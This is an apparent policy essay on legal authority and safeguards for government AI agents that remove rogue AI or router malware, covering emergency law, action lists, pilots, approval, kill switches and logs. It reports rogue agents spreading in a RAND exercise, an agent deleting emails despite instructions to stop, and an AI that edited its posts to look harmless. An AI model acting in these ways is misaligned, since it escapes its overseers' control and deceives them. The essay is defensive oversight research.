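Officials may not know at first that they are facing a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Participants played senior officials advising the president. In the first half, a cyberattack of unknown origin had hit vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, and 26 people were dead in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

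Fifty people took part. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Their recommendations depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | What participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Building a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
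| A rogue AI | Cooperating quickly with China to lock down networks |

Participants thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised, but these steps did not include sending agents into private computers.

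Once they knew about the rogue AI, participants in all four runs wanted to be able to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a response plan and rules of engagement written in advance.

RAND chose the scenario to explore loss of control, so the exercise doesn't show how likely that is or whether any response would work. But the confusion over who was responsible is realistic. Hugging Face didn't know at first that its intruders had come from OpenAI's tests. An American agent sent after an unidentified attacker could end up on a Chinese government server, and China would have good reason to see that as an attack.

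### Emergency powers in the United States

The identity of the attacker also matters in American law. Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the president can close radio stations in a proclaimed national emergency, or let a government department use or control them. The president can do the same with wired communications only if there is a war or a threat of war. The president might therefore have power over wired networks if China had launched the AI, but not if a company in California had lost control of it.

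A home Wi-Fi router sends radio signals, so government lawyers could argue that it is a radio station. Even if a court agreed, closing or taking over a station is different from searching a computer and deleting a program. The section requires the government to compensate owners fairly when it uses or controls their equipment, but doesn't clearly require compensation when the government closes the equipment down.

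JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes section 706 as rarely, if ever, invoked. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) reviews powers that might help the government oversee AI, and ranks section 706's radio provision among the "somewhat less promising". It rates the International Emergency Economic Powers Act more highly, but that Act deals with foreign threats and property in which foreigners have an interest, so it would be little help with an American family's laptop.

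The FBI could try its usual warrant under Rule 41, but that requires a crime, and if nobody controlled the AI, it might be hard to say who had committed one. Police can enter a home without a warrant to protect someone from imminent serious injury. The Supreme Court has applied that exception to danger inside a particular home, so using it to enter 100,000 computers because of a danger elsewhere would be new.

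### Emergency powers in Britain

British law fits the case better. The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines an emergency partly by the harm it threatens, including loss of life and disruption of communications, so it needn't matter who is attacking. The monarch can make emergency regulations on ministers' advice, and a senior minister can make them if going through the monarch would cause serious delay. The emergency must have happened or be about to happen, and the regulations must be necessary and urgent.

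These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They can allow officials to destroy property and can suspend other laws, presumably including the one against hacking. Their effect must be proportionate and compatible with human rights. They lapse after 30 days, or earlier if either House fails to approve them within seven days of ministers presenting them to Parliament, but ministers can make new ones. No judge has to approve the regulations first.

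According to Mason, a British journalist, no government has used these powers. More recent proposals would cover AI companies and data centres but not household devices. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* reproduces the Labour MP's proposal to let a minister shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. Australia's last-resort powers don't cover household devices either.

### What the necessity defence requires

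If no statute authorises the operation, officials might rely on necessity, a defence for someone who breaks the law to prevent something worse. American courts generally ask whether the defendant chose the lesser evil, whether the harm was imminent, whether the act could reasonably be expected to prevent it, and whether there was a legal alternative. In 2001 the Supreme Court questioned whether federal courts can accept the defence when Congress hasn't written it into a statute.

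In a 2000 case about separating conjoined twins, an English judge set out three requirements. The act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, do no more than is reasonably necessary, and not be out of proportion to the evil avoided.

Using a hunter/killer AI could easily fail these tests. Vermeer doubts that it would work, which makes it harder to argue that officials could expect it to prevent the harm. If officials could have telephoned a judge, they had a legal alternative. Nobody could promise that the agent would do only what was necessary on each device. Necessity is also a poor legal basis for an operation that an agency has planned and rehearsed, because a court considers the defence only after the damage is done.

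International law has a similar plea for states. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A state can't use the plea if it contributed to the situation, so a government whose own AI had escaped to another country probably couldn't use it to justify sending an agent there to remove that AI.

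### Fires and epidemics

On Christmas Eve 1849, San Francisco's chief magistrate, John Geary, ordered men to blow up a house in the path of a fire that was spreading through the city. The owners sued him for the value of the belongings they might otherwise have saved. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), California's Supreme Court held that he owed them nothing because public necessity justified the destruction.

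In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the US Supreme Court upheld an order to cut down a Virginia landowner's cedars, which carried a fungus that did them little harm but ruined nearby apple orchards. The owner got $100 towards the cost of felling and nothing for the trees. An infected computer is similar to a diseased tree, so if a government AI agent wiped an American's laptop, the owner might also get no compensation for the loss unless Congress decided otherwise.

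During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, British officials killed millions of animals, including healthy ones on farms next to infected farms, and the government compensated the farmers. Payment for an infected animal was based on its value before it fell ill, which is fair to farmers and gives them a reason to report disease early. Compensation might also encourage owners of infected computers to come forward.

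Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets emergency regulations provide for destroying property "with or without compensation". While the bill was in Parliament, the opposition MP Richard Allan argued for a clause on compensation. He complained that these powers "leap off the page", according to TheyWorkForYou's *New clause 3* (2003).

Firefighters can usually see whether a house stands in the fire's path, but an AI agent may mistake ordinary software on a dental practice's server for the rogue AI and wipe the server. That server was never a danger to anyone, so the dentist would have a better claim to compensation than the owner of the cedars.

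### Should the power exist in advance?

The best argument for defining the power before an emergency is that officials will otherwise improvise. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in TIME that if something went badly wrong, the government would be "scrambling to find levers". Something similar happened during the foot-and-mouth epidemic. Officials killed healthy animals on neighbouring farms, critics disputed whether the law allowed it, and Parliament widened the power only in 2002, after the cull. An early debate could also settle who decides, what an agent may access or change, and who pays.

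Britain has prepared this way before. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* describes how it entered the Second World War with detailed plans and with emergency laws that were meant to be reversible and under Parliament's control. But Mason writes elsewhere that the government then issued about 377 decrees, which severely limited free speech, the right to strike and trial by jury, with almost no oversight from judges.

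Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that senators in the 1970s found four national emergencies still in force, which gave the president power to seize property and control businesses. Congress ended them and passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to restore its oversight. Yet an emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than forty years later.

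A power to hunt rogue AI could widen in the same way. Ordinary botnets can also disrupt communications and threaten lives, so an agency that already had a hunter/killer AI would be tempted to use it against them. The agency would also have to keep the tool ready and up to date for years, during which someone could steal it or it could escape.

On balance, the law should define this power in advance, because a frightened government is likely to claim it anyway and would write worse rules in a hurry. But the law should define the emergency narrowly enough to exclude an ordinary botnet. The UK government is reviewing the whole 2004 Act, according to its *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Call for Views*, so Parliament may soon have a chance to decide whether "destruction of property" should include wiping someone's computer without their consent.

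## Conditions for authorising an AI agent

Suppose malware is still running on 5,000 home and small-office routers in one country after the agency has tried warnings and filters. The agency could send every router a fixed command. It could send an AI agent that can perform only the operations on an action list. Or it could give an agent access to the routers and a goal, with no limits except its instructions.

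The table uses invented figures to illustrate the choice. In this example, the fixed command can treat 4,000 of the routers and does nothing to the rest, while the limited agent can treat 4,500 and the unrestricted one 4,900. Each method breaks 1% of the routers it treats, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. Using the same failure rate for all three favours the agents, because engineers can test a fixed command far more thoroughly.

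| | Fixed command | Agent with an action list | Unrestricted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routers treated | 4,000 | 4,500 | 4,900 |
| Routers broken, on average | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| What a judge can read beforehand | Every step | Every possible operation, but not when the agent will use it | The goal |
| Worst plausible outcome | One fault on every matching router | A listed operation misused on every router | Harm to anything the agent can reach from the routers, including owners' computers |

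The unrestricted agent reaches 400 more routers than the limited one, but using it means accepting a worst case that the agency can't describe to a judge. For home routers, the extra reach doesn't justify that risk, especially as the agency could ask internet providers to write to those 400 owners again.

The decision on the limited agent is harder. If the agency sends the fixed command first, it needs the agent only for the remaining 1,000 routers. The agent would treat about 500 of those and break about five. An approving body could reasonably refuse the unrestricted agent and ask what conditions the limited one would have to meet.

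### A law and an outside approval

Whoever authorises an AI agent should first look for a statute that explicitly grants the power to use one without the owner's consent. Without such a statute, officials tend to stretch an old rule, as the FBI did when it used a search rule to delete malware. If that rule were stretched again to cover software that chooses what to delete, a magistrate judge would have to settle a question that Congress has never debated. The statute should say whose devices officials may enter, what they may change there, and whether software may choose among the permitted steps.

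Edgar has called for such a law for clean-ups in general. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, want a legislature's approval, not just an executive order, for any autonomous cyber weapon whose targets could include civilian systems. The main drawback is delay, because legislators may take years. If they make the power too broad, the statute will also make matters worse.

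The next condition is independent authorisation, because an agency shouldn't be the only judge of its own plan. Just Security's August 2026 article *AI-Cyber Operations* sets out eight guardrails for companies that use AI to hack on the American government's behalf. Under one of them, senior officials would certify that the AI system is fit for the work, and political leaders would certify that using it is appropriate. Several congressional committees would learn of the decision and the reasons for it, even when the answer was no.

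Certification is useful because it makes particular people responsible. But those people all belong to the government that wants the operation, so certification can't replace a judge or an independent commission.

Using an outside reviewer slows the agency somewhat, and the reviewer needs technical help. Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, argues in an article for CEPA, a think tank, that governments must be able to check what companies tell them about AI systems. Otherwise, he writes, public authority "exists only on paper". Edgar's idea of giving courts independent technical advice would meet the same need.

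The approval should also name the version of the agent. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), fixed permissions suit agents poorly because a new model, instruction or tool can change what an agent does. An agent's authority can also become inappropriate without any change to the agent, for instance if the attackers start leaving traps on the routers. The approval should therefore lapse when anyone changes the agent, and expire after a couple of weeks even if nobody does. This would sometimes stop an agency from switching to a safer model during an operation.

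### An action list that software enforces

For the routers, a workable action list might have six entries:

1. Read the model and firmware version.
2. List the running programs.
3. Take a file's digital fingerprint.
4. Stop a program whose fingerprint matches known malware.
5. Delete a file whose fingerprint matches.
6. Block one connection until the router restarts.

The list prevents the agent from escalating to a more intrusive action when a milder one fails, but only if something other than the agent enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher whose agent started deleting messages from her real inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting".

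In the router operation, a separate gateway program should pass on the listed commands and refuse all others. It should check for exact matches rather than use another AI model to interpret commands. Yan had a language model sort software tools by their consequences, then simulated a ban on each category. The model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the bans should have stopped.

Even a good list of approved recipients and tools can allow harm, because harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request appears acceptable because the recipient and the tool are both on the approved list.

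The same thing could happen on a router if the agency added two more operations, one to copy the settings file into the log and one to send the log to an evidence server. Each sounds reasonable by itself, but a settings file may contain the owner's Wi-Fi password, so the agency would end up collecting passwords without anyone having approved it.

The authorisation should list forbidden results as well as permitted actions. An agent that isn't allowed to change a router's password might do a factory reset instead, which also changes the password. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, draws a similar distinction between refusing one action and ruling out a whole way of solving the problem.

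Software can catch some of these combinations. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations in simulated office tasks. When the monitor could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. That is a large improvement, but a 5% rate would still affect many homes in a large operation.

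Several governments already recommend something like an action list for ordinary organisations. On 1 May 2026 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), and five partner agencies released guidance on adopting AI agents. Its recommendations include strict limits on what an agent may do, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. An agent restricted to such a list leaves some work unfinished. In the example, it leaves 500 routers infected, and officials have to accept that before the agent starts.

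### Tests, then a pilot

Just Security calls for tests in a cyber range, a realistic copy of a computer network where mistakes harm nobody. For routers, this means buying the affected models and installing the same firmware, as the FBI did to test its commands for Operation Masquerade. An agent needs many more tests than a command because it may act differently each time. If the 5,000 routers include 40 combinations of model and firmware, testing each combination 100 times takes 4,000 runs.

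Some of the test routers should carry instructions that an attacker might plant. Others should have malware that the agent can't remove with its listed operations, so that engineers can see whether it stops. These tests require laboratory time and second-hand routers, which isn't much for a national agency. They can't reproduce every unusual home setup, though, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in real use.

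A pilot covers part of that gap, but it has to be bigger than people tend to expect. If 1% of routers would fail, a pilot of 50 has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of showing no failures. In that case, the agency would declare success and go on to break about 50 of the 5,000. With a pilot of 300, the chance of seeing no failures drops to about 5%.

This calculation assumes that the agency picks the pilot routers at random, that failures are independent, and that conditions stay the same afterwards. Independence is the weakest assumption, because attackers who noticed the pilot could plant a misleading instruction for every later copy of the agent. The agency should therefore continue in stages after the pilot, perhaps 1,000 routers at a time with a day between stages. Digital Watch lists progressive deployment among the six agencies' recommendations.

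At a 1% failure rate, a pilot of 300 routers would break about three, so ideally all the owners would have agreed to take part. An internet provider could ask its customers for volunteers. Volunteers may have newer routers than other customers, so the agency should check that the pilot includes the old models. It should also compare the treated routers with similar ones it left alone, since a few routers go offline on any given day for other reasons.

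### Who approves a lasting change?

In their guidance, CISA and its partners call for human approval before an agent takes an action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse. According to TechInformed, the agencies' examples are system resets and the deletion of critical records. On a router, blocking a connection until the next restart is easy to reverse, but deleting a file isn't.

If a person spends two minutes approving the changes to each router, 5,000 routers take about 167 hours. One official would need more than four working weeks, and five officials could finish in a little over four days. An agency could manage this workload, but the more serious objection is that officials are likely to stop reading the changes they approve well before the last router.

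Experiments suggest that this worry is justified. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent, half of which were unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, typically in about 16 seconds. Those who saw a statement of what the action would do, linked to the evidence, approved 24% and took about 33 seconds.

Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log of the same facts in time order reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the remaining difference between the log and the statement could be due to chance. The volunteers came from social media and worked for about 20 minutes. Officials would have more training but also hundreds of times as many decisions to make.

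Some people also turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that 80 involved automatic approval. Some users had switched it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Using more agents makes this worse because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), oversight depends on a reviewer who can keep up with the agents' decisions and understand them.

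The best reply to this objection is that officials needn't approve every action separately. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which a person approves a tool, a batch of related actions or a whole plan. For the routers, officials could approve each type of lasting change once for each combination of model and firmware. Three types of change on 40 combinations would require 120 decisions. At ten minutes each, these would take 20 hours instead of 167, leaving an engineer time to try each change on a test router first.

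Yan's experiment seems at first to count against this. In it, 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action separately. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower.

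The reason is that participants put off most decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which meant deciding later at a prompt. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, a person had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically. Whenever someone had chosen "never", the software blocked the action. The tasks were everyday errands, and Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group, so the size of the difference may not carry over to a government operation. But the overreach came mostly from people approving actions at a prompt, and approving 5,000 routers separately has the same weakness.

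An agency that approves by type should therefore make nearly all its decisions in advance. It could allow the agent to read firmware versions and make temporary blocks, and forbid it to change passwords or move to other devices. Officials would approve each type of deletion before the agent started. If a router doesn't fit any approved type, the agent should skip it and list it for people to review later, rather than prompt an official who may be tired and just say yes.

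Officials shouldn't move an action from "ask" to "allow" just because they have approved it 500 times. Participants' accounts in *Let the Agent Do It?* suggest that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue.

With approval by type, one bad decision would affect about 125 routers in this example, rather than harming a single household. Treating ten routers of each type and then pausing would limit the damage.

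The type of action must also be as narrow as "delete the file with this fingerprint from this folder on this router model". An agent limited in this way mostly works out which of several fixed commands suits the router. This gives up some of the advantages of using an agent, but a judge can understand what the agent is allowed to do.

### Stopping the agent and recording its work

Being able to shut down an agent keeps it from repeating a mistake on hundreds of routers while people work out what went wrong. Just Security recommends that before anyone tests an agent, engineers build in ways to restrict it or shut it down, and that operators be trained to use them. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (Herpig, 2025) lists red flags that include lacking or losing operational control and causing injury or death.

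The method for stopping the agent can't depend on the agent obeying instructions. The agent in Yan's anecdote kept deleting emails after the researcher told it to stop. For the routers, the gateway could cut the agent's connection, and could do so automatically whenever more than two routers in a batch of 100 failed to come back online.

Even if the agent did no worse than the expected 1%, that rule would halt about four of the 50 batches by chance, and staff would have to be on duty to investigate each halt. Cutting the connection can also leave a router partway through a change, so engineers should design every listed operation to finish or undo itself without further orders.

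Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a way to stop an agent by revoking its legal authority. Before an agent acted, someone would register it to a person or organisation responsible for it, and software would check its authority at each act. Revoking that authority would cancel the agent's credentials and any derived from them. The record would also show how long the agent kept running after it lost its authority, which would matter to an owner whose router broke during that time.

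Registration would make it clear from the start who is responsible for an agent. But an old router doesn't check a register before it runs a command, so revoking an agent's registration would work here only if the agency's gateway enforced it. The scheme needs a registry that a government runs or accredits. Blycha and colleagues list testing the scheme in practice as an open question.

Without logs, the agent's own account could be the only evidence of what it did. One agent that AISI tested edited its earlier posts to look harmless, so an agent shouldn't be able to change its own logs. Just Security calls for detailed, tamper-proof logs. According to TechInformed, the six agencies also want several independent systems to check what an agent reports, and a person to review any request to delete a log.

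The gateway should write the log, recording each command and the router's reply. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because a complete log contains details of 5,000 home networks. A court could keep the only full copy and delete it once the deadline for owners' claims has passed.

### What the agency owes afterwards

Owners can undo a change or make a claim only if they are told about it. The gateway's log can supply the wording for each router's notice, such as "we deleted one file and blocked one connection, which you can restore by restarting". Letters in the German trial cost about 80 cents each, so writing to all 5,000 owners at that price would cost around €4,000. Internet providers would have to supply the addresses or post the letters themselves.

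Compensation stops a few unlucky owners from paying for a repair that benefits everyone else. At $100 each, replacing 1% of the 5,000 routers would cost $5,000, and replacing all of them would cost $500,000. The agency should set the money aside before it starts.

Most proposals for AI agents concentrate on blame. Just Security recommends stronger penalties for companies that break their contracts or act negligently or recklessly. Those penalties may make companies more careful, but a fine paid to the government doesn't compensate an owner whose router is damaged.

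Nayak and colleagues have drafted treaty wording that would make a state responsible for harm its autonomous system causes, even if no person chose the target. A state could escape responsibility by showing that the system had passed their test of human control and had acted outside its programmed limits. A router owner should object to that exception, because it could excuse the state when an agent exceeds its limits, which is the danger the owner has to fear.

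It's also unclear what the company that built the model owes the public. According to Blycha and colleagues, California filed a lawsuit on 16 November 2026 alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case may give courts a chance to define adequate safeguards.

Without public reporting, it is easier for an agency to repeat a failure that nobody outside knows about. *Active Cyber Defense* (Herpig, 2023) lists an impact assessment and transparency after the operation among the norms that states should follow. For the routers, a useful report would show how many the agent treated, skipped and broke, how often the gateway refused a command, and how much the agency paid owners. Publishing this would reveal a little about the agency's methods to attackers, so the agency might have to withhold some details for a few months.

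*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber operation. The body could privately question the officials who reviewed the operation, since a false story is harder to keep up in person than on paper. The paper notes that American law requires notice to Congress within 48 hours for certain military operations, mainly ones to kill or capture particular people, but only quarterly briefings on military cyber operations.

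Malik and colleagues found that at most one of the six oversight bodies they studied could lawfully receive such a notice today. That body is the pair of congressional intelligence committees in the United States, which could receive it only for operations under intelligence law. In Britain and Australia, the laws that give committees access to secrets also keep them from examining current operations. Canada's restriction is milder, since a minister can delay a review but must give reasons and allow it once the operation ends.

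The 72-hour rule also excludes purely defensive tools, to avoid discouraging governments from using them. A router clean-up would probably fall under that exclusion. From the owners' point of view, the exclusion is a mistake, because an agent can break a router whether or not the agency calls the operation defensive.

### How the proposals compare

None of these proposals was written for the owner of an infected router, and each has gaps as a result.

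| Proposal | Situation it addresses | Main safeguard | What a router owner would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight guardrails | Companies hacking foreign criminals for the American government | Testing, certification, monitoring, a stop, logs and reports | Independent approval, notice and compensation |
| Measures approved in advance | Companies containing AI agents on systems they control | Narrow, reversible steps | Rules for entering the owner's device |
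| Six-agency guidance | Organisations adopting agents for their own work | Limited permissions, and human approval for serious actions | A legal basis for entry, and notice |
| 72-hour notice | Offensive operations that could affect civilian infrastructure | Questions from legislators | Cover for clean-ups that count as defensive |
| Registration | Agents working across organisations | A responsible person for every agent | Evidence that the agent won't break the router |
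| Score for human control | Autonomous cyber weapons | A minimum score before use | A score that different raters agree on |

The eight guardrails are the most complete set for running an operation. The author's colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had warned that operators could lose control of hacking agents if the agents pursued the wrong aims, an adversary exploited them, or several failed together. The guardrails address those dangers with technical controls and a narrower choice of targets. They would still let agents work with little or no human input once an operation has begun.

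Baldoni proposes a simpler rule, under which governments would approve narrow, reversible measures in advance, such as suspending an agent or revoking its access, so that companies could act at once. The rule applies to systems that the company itself controls, and he says that entering a third country's infrastructure needs government authorisation. An agency could use "narrow and reversible" as a test for its list of permitted actions, but it couldn't cite his rule to justify acting without a judge's approval.

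Nayak and colleagues try to turn human control into a number. They score a system from 0 to 1 on how well its operators understand it (U), can predict its actions (P), can override it (O), have time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A). The total is:

Score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

The pass mark rises with the probability, *p*, that the most civilian of the possible targets really is civilian:

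Pass mark = 0.70*p* + 0.30(1 − 1/*R*)

The paper sets *R*, the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, at 15. If *p* is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.875. All eleven real operations scored in the paper fell well below that mark. The paper also designed a hypothetical defensive AI system with a legal review, logs and a stop mechanism, and gave it a passing score of 0.91.

The system did not pass when three independent raters scored it. They gave it between 0.80 and 0.82, below the threshold it was designed to clear. The raters were separate copies of a language model, not people, so this is only a rough check. Nayak and colleagues report the result and call the system's pass the weakest claim in their paper. They also say the weights are illustrative.

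Home routers are clearly civilian, so *p* is 1 and the pass mark rises to 0.98, which the model system would fail even on its designers' own score. A ratio of military advantage to harm also doesn't suit a clean-up, so an approving body shouldn't use the number as a pass mark.

The five questions behind the score are more useful. One is how long people have between seeing an action and losing the chance to reverse it. If the agent deletes a file immediately, they have almost no time. If the router has enough storage, the agent could instead disable the file and keep it for a week, which would give the agency and the owner time to discover that it wasn't malware.
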